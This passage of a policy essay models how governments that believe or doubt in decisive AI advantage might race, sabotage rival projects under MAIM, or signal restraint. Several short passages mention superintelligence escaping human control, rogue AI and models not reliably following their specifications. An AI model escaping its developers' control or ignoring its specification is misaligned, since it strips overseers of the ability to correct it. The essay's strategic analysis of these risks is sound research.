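A costly signal works better because a government of the other kind would not be willing to copy it. Suppose a government accepts a limit on its computing power that lowers its chance of being first by 0.4. With V at 5, this lowers its expected payoff by 2. For a believer, with V at 100, the loss would be 40, which is more than the 30 it gains by keeping its rival out of the race. A rival that saw a government accept the limit could therefore conclude that the government was not a believer, provided the rival could check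 that the limit was real.

Signals of determination are more dangerous. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing troops abroad and making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break as examples. These acts are convincing partly because they create a real risk of war that a less determined state would not accept. A crash programme to build AGI would also convince the rival that the government was determined, but it would show that the government thought the prize was extremely valuable too. A believer who wanted only to look determined could therefore unintentionally raise the doubter's V.

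The believer might instead try to show its evidence. In Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. If Japan could have convinced the Russians of this, they might have offered a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. A government with proof that AI was speeding up its laboratories would face much the same choice, since the most persuasive proof might be details that helped its rival catch up.

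### Sabotage and the rival convinced late

A doubter that starts to worry has another option besides racing. It can try to stop the believer's project by cyberattack, by sabotage or with missiles. This would be preventive action, meant to stop a future shift in power, whereas a pre-emptive attack answers an imminent one. Let q again be the doubter's belief that the project will bring a decisive advantage. Let s be the chance that sabotage works, L the loss that the doubter would suffer if the believer gained that advantage, and k the cost of sabotage, including any retaliation. The doubter acts when

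q × s × L > k

If L is 100, k is 10 and s is 0.5, the rival sabotages once q is above 0.2. If the believer hardens its data centres and s falls to 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.5. At an s of 0.1, sabotage is never worthwhile, even for a rival that is certain of the danger.

Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), sorts the ways of averting such attacks into three groups that fit this formula fairly well. Protecting and hiding facilities lowers s, and threatening to retaliate raises k. Reassuring the rival, for example by offering to share the technology, reduces what it expects to lose. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct. He also notes that threats of retaliation are weaker against covert attacks, because the victim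 may not know whom to punish.

So far, doubt has protected the believer. This fits Fearon's second main explanation for war, which needs no disagreement at all. A state that is growing stronger can offer its rival generous terms today but cannot bind itself to go on offering them. Let p₁ be its chance of winning a war this year and p₂ its chance from next year onwards. Let c be the declining state's cost of fighting and δ the weight that both states give to next year compared with this one. The declining state attacks now if

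δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose the disputed object is worth 1 a year, p₁ and c are both 0.5, and δ is 0.9. If p₂ will be 0.9, fighting at once is worth 4.5 to the declining state, while peace is worth at most 1.45, even if the rising state gives up everything in the first year. If p₂ will be only 0.55, peace can be worth 4.6, so the declining state has no reason to attack. A declining state that believed in fast takeoff would expect the first case, and one that doubted it would expect roughly the second.

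Fearon therefore thinks Blainey's argument is misleading here, since preventive war happens partly because the two sides agree about how power will shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to superintelligence and gives more weight to the one behind preventive war, the problem of making binding commitments.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) add in *Known Unknowns* that large shifts in power usually come from a state's own military investments, which it could choose not to make. When rivals can see such an investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. When a state can hide the investment, it may hope to present its rivals with a fait accompli, and a worried rival may attack without conclusive evidence of it.

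Visibility deters a power from building only if its rival understands what it is seeing. A doubter with satellite pictures of every data centre its rival builds might still see only an expensive commercial bet. The believer could then build openly without fear of attack until the doubter changed its mind, which might happen during construction.

Whether the doubter attacks depends on the timing of that change. Suppose that over three years its q rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and then to 0.6, while hardening cuts s from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.1. The threshold for sabotage rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to a level q cannot reach. The doubter therefore never attacks, although by the end it thinks the danger more likely than not. If its q had reached 0.3 in the first year, when the threshold was 0.2, it would have attacked.

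A believer therefore has good reason to finish its defences before its rival becomes convinced, and to say little in the meantime. But if the rival can see the defences being strengthened, it may attack sooner. A rival with a q of 0.25 might prefer to wait for better evidence if its chance of success would stay at 0.5. If it sees that the chance will soon drop to 0.2, a later attack will be worthwhile only if q doubles, whereas an attack now is worth 12.5 to it and costs 10.

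Hardening may also change whether a half-convinced rival turns first to racing or to sabotage. On the earlier figures, such a rival joins the race when its q reaches about 0.3. If s is 0.5, it would turn to sabotage before that, when q reaches 0.2. If s is 0.2, it would race first and consider sabotage only if q passed 0.5. This comparison is rough because it treats the two decisions separately, when a government could do both.

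A rival that becomes convinced very late may no longer be able to race usefully. If starting late raised its chance of being first by only 0.1, racing would be worthwhile only if V were above 100, and even a fully convinced government would not race. It could still choose sabotage, which is worth 18 against a cost of 10 when q is 0.9 and s is 0.2. The most dangerous doubter in this example is one that changes its mind suddenly and completely, too late to compete but before the believer has secured its project. This possibility matters for MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), a proposal that rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

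### Whether faster progress would help

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argues that if uncertainty is the source of the trouble, it might be best to get through it quickly. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals can do or intend to do and tend to assume the worst. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises. Faster development would shorten the period before AGI, if rivals could follow that development. AGI itself might then help by simulating crises and warning leaders how an adversary was likely to interpret their moves.

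The misreading example supports Kreps. The race there starts only because one government misreads the other's plans, and seeing those plans clearly would prevent it. In the other two examples, though, uncertainty keeps the doubter from acting. If it saw fast progress, it would conclude that the prize was larger than it had thought. It would start racing if its V rose from 5 to 40, and it would turn to sabotage if its q passed 0.2. Kreps's argument is therefore much stronger for openness about what governments intend than for openness about how powerful AI is becoming, and rapid progress would mostly provide the latter.

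Speed could also make each remaining year more dangerous. Suppose the ambiguous period carries a 3 per cent chance of a serious crisis each year. The total chance of a crisis is then about 46 per cent over 20 years and about 14 per cent over five. But if haste pushed the yearly risk above roughly 11.5 per cent, the five-year period would be more dangerous than the 20-year one. Miles Brundage, who takes the opposite side in the same volume, expects competitors to cut corners. He points out that AI companies once held back new models for many months before release, whereas by 2025 they described outside testing that lasted a few days to a few weeks. He grants that more mature safety procedures explain some of the change.

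Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of ambiguity that faster development could shorten. Brundage predicted in the same year that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period is already short, and faster development would mainly leave governments less time to react.

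She also assumes enough openness for governments to follow test results and the scale of training runs. She recognises that a state might prefer secrecy if it hoped for a temporary advantage, and proposes small, verifiable steps towards openness. In the racing example the temptation to keep secrets is strong, since the believer gains 30 if its rival stays unconcerned. AGI simulations might not remove the distrust either, because a government would have to decide whether to believe a forecast from a rival's system, as it would with any other statement from that rival. Kreps suggests that states agree in advance on how to test such systems and what assumptions to feed into them. This would make the forecasts easier to trust, but states would have to reach that agreement before they had the systems that were meant to help them agree.

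## Threats to sabotage an AI project when the rival doubts the danger

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that if a state tried to build superintelligence in an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance," rival great powers would sabotage its project. They reasoned that every power would foresee this, so none would make the bid. They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that keeps nuclear powers from attacking one another.

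Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a state that attacks can expect devastating retaliation, whereas under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that races to build advanced AI can expect its project to fail before it finishes. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM therefore doesn't require retaliation. Nor does the victim need to know who was responsible, because a developer that expects sabotage from somebody already has a reason to hold back.

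The threat comes in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder. It starts with covert interference, then rises to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether those measures are enough.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that powers are already in a state of MAIM and should try to preserve it. The first claim depends on AI projects being exposed to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja describe data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, laboratories with lax security, and chip supply chains that a major power could block for months or years.

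A state that can wreck a data centre will not do so unless it sees a reason to. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear deterrence effective, including that both sides understand the situation. They judged that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) did not yet meet this condition. Deterrence also depends on what the leading power thinks its rival believes. A rival that doubts the danger might deter the leader by accident if the leader wrongly assumes it is alarmed, while an alarmed rival would not deter a leader that thought it complacent.

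### Delaney's three steps

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) think tank, breaks the argument into three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and assigns a probability to each. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur, though he says the logic would also work with the roles reversed.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI. This means that the Communist Party falls or that China stops being a great power. Delaney gives this about 70 per cent.
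2. If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. He gives this about 60 per cent.
3. If that happens, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives this about 60 per cent too.

Delaney multiplies the three probabilities to estimate a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM will restrain American development. The first, 70 per cent, is a forecast of what Beijing will come to believe. Delaney expects Chinese awareness to grow greatly as AI improves, but adds that the Chinese establishment may find talk of a decisive strategic advantage hard to take seriously. If the first figure were 30 per cent, with the others unchanged, the result would fall to about 11 per cent. The same arithmetic gives the chance of a more dangerous outcome, in which China's sabotage causes a serious delay and the United States presses on anyway.

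| Chance that China expects to be disempowered | Serious sabotage | Sabotage, and the US backs down | Sabotage, and the US presses on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| 70% (Delaney) | 42% | 25% | 17% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% | 7% |

China's doubt about the danger therefore makes both MAIM's success and a confrontation less likely. Even if Beijing were fully convinced of the danger, MAIM would be more likely to fail than to succeed.

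The calculation treats the three steps as largely independent, which overstates MAIM's prospects if the rival doubts the danger. Delaney expects the strength of China's conviction to determine how far it would go, so a leadership that had only just accepted the danger might stop at mild measures. If the first figure fell to 30 per cent and the second to 40 per cent, the result would be about 7 per cent.

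American beliefs affect the third step. Delaney thinks Washington might back down partly because the American public doesn't much care about a DSA, and because a negotiated settlement could get the country most of what it wants. A government that expected ASI to decide the contest permanently would find these reasons less persuasive. It might also think China was bluffing, since Delaney notes that Beijing has not followed through on many of its "final warnings". So if America is a believer and China is a doubter, China is less likely to attack and America is less likely to yield.

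### Whether Beijing would see the danger

Delaney gives several reasons to expect that China would threaten to sabotage an American project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). China has capable intelligence services and a strong interest in American AI, and American laboratories probably could not keep their technical progress secret. A takeoff lasting months or years would give China time to notice. China would also have reason to fear the project, because an ASI that escaped American control could disempower both countries.

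However, he thinks a larger share of influential people in China than in America doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could be working on other designs when American superintelligence takes it by surprise. He also points out that stealing a rival's plans is easier than predicting what an unprecedented technology will do, so leaders might not be alarmed even if their spies report everything correctly.

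Interviews in the journalist Derek Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (September 2026) suggest how this could happen. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says Americans ask whether each new AI result means AGI is close, while China's leaders have not been drawn to that conclusion. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. She thinks each country imagines a future that suits what it already has (chips in America, factories in China) and so may fail to recognise what the other is building.

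China might also take ASI seriously and still not attack, because it expected to catch up. Karl Mueller suggests in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, in the belief that China would make better use of it. China would then want to steal American research, and sabotage would damage that research. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control and use an AGI that a private company had built. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who believes that Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most observers think, told Thompson that these firms also see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on American work on alignment and security.

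Delaney doubts this would be enough, because China has fewer advanced chips and might not keep up even with the same models. A state with no hope of keeping up would have more reason to attack, so the most likely saboteur may be a country that is barely competing. Delaney mentions Russia, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in Russia's position might prefer outright war if it could neither steal its rivals' best models nor disrupt their work.

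A published Chinese response to MAIM is hard to find. Delaney's survey of the debate draws mainly on the original paper, its critics at RAND, IAPS and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja. Hendrycks and Khoja write that we should assume Chinese analysts are "just as alert" as American ones to the strategic importance of AI, but they cite no Chinese source. They reasonably point out that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. But using such a plan against a nuclear power is a much bigger step than preparing it, and Wildeford and Delaney think leaders would first need to be very confident that ASI was as dangerous as the theory holds.

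### Whether a superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence

A government might also understand the argument but reject it because it thinks its nuclear weapons would keep it safe. James Fearon defends this view in the same volume as Mueller's chapter. States once had to defeat an enemy's army before they could destroy its cities. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement, so a weak state could deter a strong one. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

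He compares old wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which the sides bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the side with the better army, and a country facing conquest would care a great deal.

To escape this, the owner of an AGI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a single strike or build a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both unlikely. A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and nobody could rehearse it at full scale. Even a very intelligent system would struggle to estimate the odds of success. The rival could also add decoys, move its forces unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A perfect missile shield would encourage the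 rival to find other ways of delivering its weapons. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, however good the computer.

Fearon concedes that AGI could help a country seize territory that its opponent did not consider vital, and he names a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting might matter. He isn't sure whether one side could gain a large, if temporary, advantage in cyberspace. He also acknowledges that states that felt less secure might build more weapons or adopt riskier nuclear postures.

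Sheehan told Thompson that he also doubts superintelligence would give a country a decisive strategic advantage, and that nuclear security specialists "have a very hard time getting behind that idea". He was responding to a claim he attributed to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese superintelligence could demolish America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. This is one expert's account of his conversations, so it is weak evidence of what specialists generally think. But governments would probably ask these specialists for advice, and a government that accepted their view would have much less reason to attack a rival's AI project.

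Fearon's examples are limited to capabilities that he can imagine. Rendall and colleagues object that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that people asking whether ASI could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it does little to help a government decide what to do. Fearon answers that if we assume AGI could have any power consistent with physics, the only rational course is to destroy all such work everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing would then make little sense, because no government could be trusted with the result. He therefore partly agrees with the advocates of MAIM that someone who truly believed in unlimited ASI would have a strong motive for sabotage.

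MAIM also assumes that nuclear deterrence is strong now but would weaken once somebody built ASI. Until then, America's nuclear weapons would make China hesitate to attack American data centres. China would take that risk only if it expected its own nuclear weapons to stop protecting it once America had ASI. If Fearon is right, China could survive an American ASI, and attacking would mean risking nuclear war to prevent it.

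### Unclear red lines

Critics of MAIM mostly accept that the rival is worried but question whether it could act on that worry. Their first objection is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack, because AI improves gradually, whereas everyone can recognise a nuclear strike. Wildeford and Delaney expect the leader to exploit this by "salami slicing", taking many small steps, none of which seems to justify a response.

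Hendrycks and Khoja answer that what they call an "intelligence recursion" is a usable red line. A project would cross it when a huge fleet of AIs was designing the next generation with no human researchers involved. They add that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold. In the worst case, an early act of mild sabotage would show the other side that it had gone too far.

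David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (April 2025), thinks that a red line at fully automated research comes too late, since a recursion might finish before anyone could respond. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because AI abilities advance together, so a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce ASI, and that inspections could support earlier red lines. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state would have to threaten sabotage to win the right to inspect, but could not tell when to carry out the threat without inspections.

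The argument for vague red lines works fairly well between two powers that fear the same thing. To use Delaney's own example, Russia does not need to know exactly which intrusion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, because it knows what NATO is worried about. But when a rival that doubts the danger of AI says nothing, the leader has no reason to read its silence as a deliberately vague threat, and may well conclude that there is no red line.

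Mild sabotage by the believer would also confuse the doubter. Suppose the United States came to fear a large Chinese data centre that Beijing thought of as a cloud service for factories. An attack meant as a warning about superintelligence would look to Beijing like an unprovoked attack on its economy. Hendrycks and Khoja call a bid for dominance through superintelligence a possible act of war and the threat to sabotage it self-defence, but a government that does not believe such dominance is possible would not see the sabotage as self-defence.

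### Poor visibility

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that even alert governments could not watch each other well enough. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but a government that counts them can still miss progress from better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, R1, that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts and be spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying can itself raise tensions, especially since a spy who measures a rival's progress could also steal the secrets behind it.

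These problems could lead a state to overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. Arnold imagines American analysts watching China stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly concluding that China is about to reach superintelligence. They might also miss a new design that would actually achieve it. If both sides fear a sudden breakthrough, each may want to strike before the other does. A state could also spread false information to make its AI look less advanced than it is.

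Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say it does so in any race to ASI. They claim that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections, and that frontier projects are currently too big and too badly guarded to hide. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks dropping MAIM would remove the problem, but it doesn't show that MAIM would deter a rival, because a threat can be useless even when the alternatives are also dangerous.

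The DeepSeek episode also counts against relying on intelligence agencies. Tracking Chinese AI was already part of American agencies' job, yet Washington was still surprised. A government that doubts the danger would probably look less hard and take longer to interpret what it found. Inspections would help more with finding evidence than with interpreting it, since an inspector can confirm how many chips a building holds without persuading anyone at home that they matter.

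### Escalation and the limits of sabotage

The remaining objection is that sabotage would be either too weak to stop a project or too dangerous to attempt. Abecassis expects it mostly to cause delay, since developers can restart damaged training runs and spread their computing across many sites. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. A state that believed it was close to permanent dominance would accept considerable delay. To deter such a state, the saboteur might have to threaten punishment beyond the AI project, which would carry a much higher risk of war.

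*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of three RAND researchers who wrote an early critique of MAIM, says that the threat of sabotage "just isn't credible", since neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could deter the saboteur, citing the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja used much the same American threat as evidence that vague red lines work. If that threat works, it should also discourage China from sabotaging American data centres.

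Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even if it failed to stop the project. They argue that the racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. If it ignored warnings and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know that it was determined and could decide what to do next. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also say norms could change once officials understand ASI, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

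The comparison with Iran is weak on the most important point, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. The Allied raids on German heavy water production are also a poor guide, since those countries were already at war. The point about norms is better, but if officials have yet to understand ASI, MAIM is a forecast and doesn't describe the great powers' situation today.

### When both sides sabotage

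*Superintelligence Strategy* expresses the hope that the threat of sabotage will make actual sabotage unnecessary. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper published in June, is more pessimistic. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring them the highest economic growth, but in a single round both choose sabotage.

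Root then adds the sudden arrival of "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of striking first, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. In the RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, by contrast, repeated play could sustain restraint if AGI was far enough away. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model only after he includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others. The two countries might then work together to limit who has AGI.

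Root's abstract mentions no difference between the two players' beliefs about AGI. In the single round, sabotage is the better choice whatever the other player does, provided both think that holding the other back is worth more than the growth they give up. A country that doubts the danger would see little benefit in that, so it would probably leave its rival's project alone. A country that believes in the danger would still have reason to sabotage the doubter, so the likely result is one-sided sabotage by the more worried country, even if it is also in the lead.

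Abecassis has seen something like Root's outcome in tabletop exercises. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not yet seen sabotage stop development, though he acknowledged the sample was small.

### The cost of dismissing superintelligence

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues argued that officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it and little concrete evidence about it. This doubt, they argued, makes officials less likely to start a preventive war but more likely to neglect the danger that AI will escape human control. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine America or China going to war over what looks like harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival.

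Their claim is a judgement about how officials will behave, not based on a survey of officials, but it fits the rest of the argument about MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to attack an ASI project because they fear loss of control as well as domination. Even the racing state's allies might be alarmed. A government that regards ASI as fantasy will have neither fear, but one that merely trusts its nuclear deterrent could still worry about a rogue AI and might sabotage a reckless project for that reason. Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI systems might threaten security by acting on their own, so his case for calm about a DSA does not extend to loss of control.

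Doubt may also last until the rival's AI is plainly going through an intelligence explosion, when there might be little time to try the lower rungs of the escalation ladder first. Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if such an explosion was plainly under way.

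Anyone who wants MAIM to work therefore has a reason to alarm the doubter early. Delaney lists raising China's concern about a race to ASI among the policies that supporters of MAIM might favour, while those who would rather see America race should try to reassure Beijing and protect their data centres. On Delaney's figures, if the chance that China feels threatened rose from 30 to 70 per cent, the chance that sabotage makes America back down would rise from 11 to 25 per cent, and the chance that America presses on after serious sabotage would rise from 7 to 17 per cent. Wildeford and Delaney read the case for MAIM as implying that a convinced China would also speed up its own AI development.

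## Reassuring a rival without persuading it to race

If the United States expects AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), it could try to prevent sabotage or war by promising not to abuse that advantage. But a government would be unlikely to make such a promise unless it took the advantage seriously. So while the promise might reassure a rival that already feared American superintelligence, a rival that thought of AI mainly as a way to run factories would learn that the United States expected to be able to overthrow it.

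Suppose that conquest would cost the rival 100 and a preventive war would cost it 20. Let q be the chance, in the rival's view, that the United States will gain a DSA, and p the chance that it would then use it for conquest. The rival prefers peace as long as

q × p < 20/100

A promise that lowers p from 0.3 to 0.2 reassures a rival whose q is 0.9, because the danger it sees falls from 0.27 to 0.18. But suppose the same promise makes a doubter take AI more seriously and raises its q from 0.1 to 0.5. The danger it sees then rises from 0.03 to 0.1, even though it believes the promise. That is still too low for war, but in the earlier racing example, a doubter joined the race once its q passed about 0.3. A promise about how America would use a DSA does not reduce what a rival could gain by getting one first.

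*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) derives this condition for the case where q is 1. Both sides in its formal model know that the advantage is coming, so the rival is always a believer. The paper's wider discussion allows for doubt and describes how the United States could make its promise credible.

### What restraint means

Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, and Guest, of IAPS, define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) to threaten another country's survival. Restraint means that the United States decides not to trample its adversaries even if its AI would make this easy. It doesn't include refusing to build superintelligence or deliberately letting rivals keep up. Patell and Guest are far from sure that a DSA is possible, but they worry that foreign governments may fear one anyway and attack.

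America would have to keep a promise of restraint even after a huge change in its position. A country that needs allies and trade has reasons to keep its word, and a dominant country might not have those reasons. American leaders may also change, or the same leaders may grow more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

Sacrifices don't solve this problem, because an aggressive government would make any sacrifice that a peaceful one would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing one. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 from dominating its rival, and either government would lose 20 in a preventive war. The aggressive government would give up as much as 120 to avoid the war and keep its chance of dominance. A peaceful government gains nothing from dominance, so it would give up only as much as 20. The limit on computing power in the earlier example was a convincing signal because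 it was a greater sacrifice for a believer than for a doubter, but here the aggressive government, which the rival most wants to identify, is willing to sacrifice the most.

A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word is more promising. If the penalty were at least as large as the gain from trampling, which is 100 in this example, even an aggressive government would keep its promise, and the rival wouldn't need to know which kind of government it faced. But Patell and Guest doubt that damage to America's reputation would be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries could do little to a state that dominated them.

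### Measures available now

Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. They start with diplomacy. Private assurances are easy to make whether or not they are sincere, and they would be even less credible once the United States had a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Regular meetings would still let a rival watch for changes in American aims, and let the United States find out whether the rival believed its promises. American diplomats could also stress uses of AI that benefit everyone, such as eradicating diseases. A rival that doubts AI will confer such an advantage could hear this without becoming alarmed, but a promise to let it survive would alarm it.

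The government could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their AI should behave. This might reassure a believing rival a little, but developers can rewrite the documents, and training does not reliably make models obey them. The rival would need proof that every known system complied, that no secret ones existed, and that compliant systems would not help build successors without the same limits. A doubting rival would probably see the change as ordinary company policy.

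Another proposal is to give Congress more control over the use of force. The wording would matter, because an AI-enabled first strike might involve no troops and be over in a day. A 2014 bill on war powers, for example, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Congress could also tighten the rules on covert action, whose current exceptions might keep most of its members uninformed indefinitely. Such laws would make a surprise attack somewhat harder before the United States had a DSA, but afterwards they would help only if Congress was willing to object. They are unlikely to alarm a doubter, because Americans already argue about war powers for reasons unrelated to AI, as they did over the 2025 air strikes on Iran.

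Changes to Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most secret weapons, are riskier. The Pentagon could bar the defence secretary from withholding details of AI-derived weapons from most of Congress, and declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. Patell and Guest recognise that this could suggest new weapons are on the way, and they give a similar warning about updating the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. They think the benefits probably outweigh the risk, since new rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) rather than a lesser military technology. This reasoning is fair for a rival that already expects a DSA, but weak evidence could still move a government that had hardly considered one.

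Measures with an ordinary explanation are the least likely to alarm a doubter, but that explanation also makes them less convincing to a believer. Patell and Guest encounter this problem when they discuss research on making models follow their specifications. Developers would do much of this research anyway, so it is weak evidence of American intentions unless the government also announces that the research is meant as restraint, and that announcement might alarm the doubter.

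An American promise to use the power of AI responsibly might not reveal much about how powerful Washington expects AI to become, because the government has already made strong claims in public. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, published in January 2026, quotes the Trump administration's National Security Strategy as saying that AI "will decide the future of military power". Still, governments make grand claims about many technologies, and a skeptical rival that had dismissed this one as a slogan might pay more attention if the Pentagon started writing rules for a world that America dominated.

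### Binding a state that is already dominant

Patell and Guest describe three more speculative mechanisms, which they think the United States is very unlikely to accept today. One is escrow, in which America would house a large share of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if America attacked a rival. But assets that seem enormous now might matter little to an economy transformed by AI. A dominant America might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

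Another mechanism would build limits into the weapons themselves. A missile could, for example, disable itself on entering an adversary's airspace. Such a limit is easier to agree on than a rule against striking first, because the missile only has to determine its location, not who started the war. Most of the American arsenal would need such limits, and rivals would need to check that nobody was building replacements without them.

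The third is automatic punishment, such as a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An adversary might try to trigger the switch with false evidence, and the harsher the punishment, the more certain America would want to be that this could not work.

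These mechanisms could reassure a believing rival more than the milder measures, because they might still work after the United States had gained its advantage. They are probably also the worst measures to try on a doubter, because a country that gave up control of its chips or put a kill switch on its own data centres would be showing that it considered AI extraordinarily powerful. The doubter might feel safer from America and still decide that it needed a superintelligence of its own.

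Patell and Guest accept that America would struggle to convince an adversary of its restraint if the adversary was sure that America would gain a DSA and want to use it. They are more hopeful about realistic adversaries, who may doubt that a DSA is possible, that America is on track to get one, or that America would use one against them. An adversary that expected to catch up would need reassurance only until it did. But much of this optimism depends on the adversary's doubts about AI lasting, and some of the measures meant to reassure it could remove those doubts.

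### Riding out the transition

A government could instead prepare to survive whichever forecast turns out to be right. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper published in April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making America's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They took inspiration from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and to leave decision-makers as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

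In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants better intelligence on foreign AI, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and data centres that are dispersed, hardened and partly hidden. In his view, MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence by making the threat to strike first permanent.

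A government reveals less by promising not to sabotage a rival than by promising not to trample it, because it could make the first promise without expecting a decisive strategic advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps. In February 2026, he wrote that, according to most reports on official Chinese perceptions, experts there see a gradual competition and no approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage. If both governments agree with him, they give up little by promising not to sabotage each other. He concedes that a single dramatic threshold could change this. A government that had ruled out sabotage would then have to break its word or watch its rival cross the threshold.

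Resilience is useful even if no such threshold exists. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) considers a world in which AI accidents are routine and finds that modest advantages in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge. A government would therefore have reason to protect its power grid and data centres even if it were certain takeoff would be slow.

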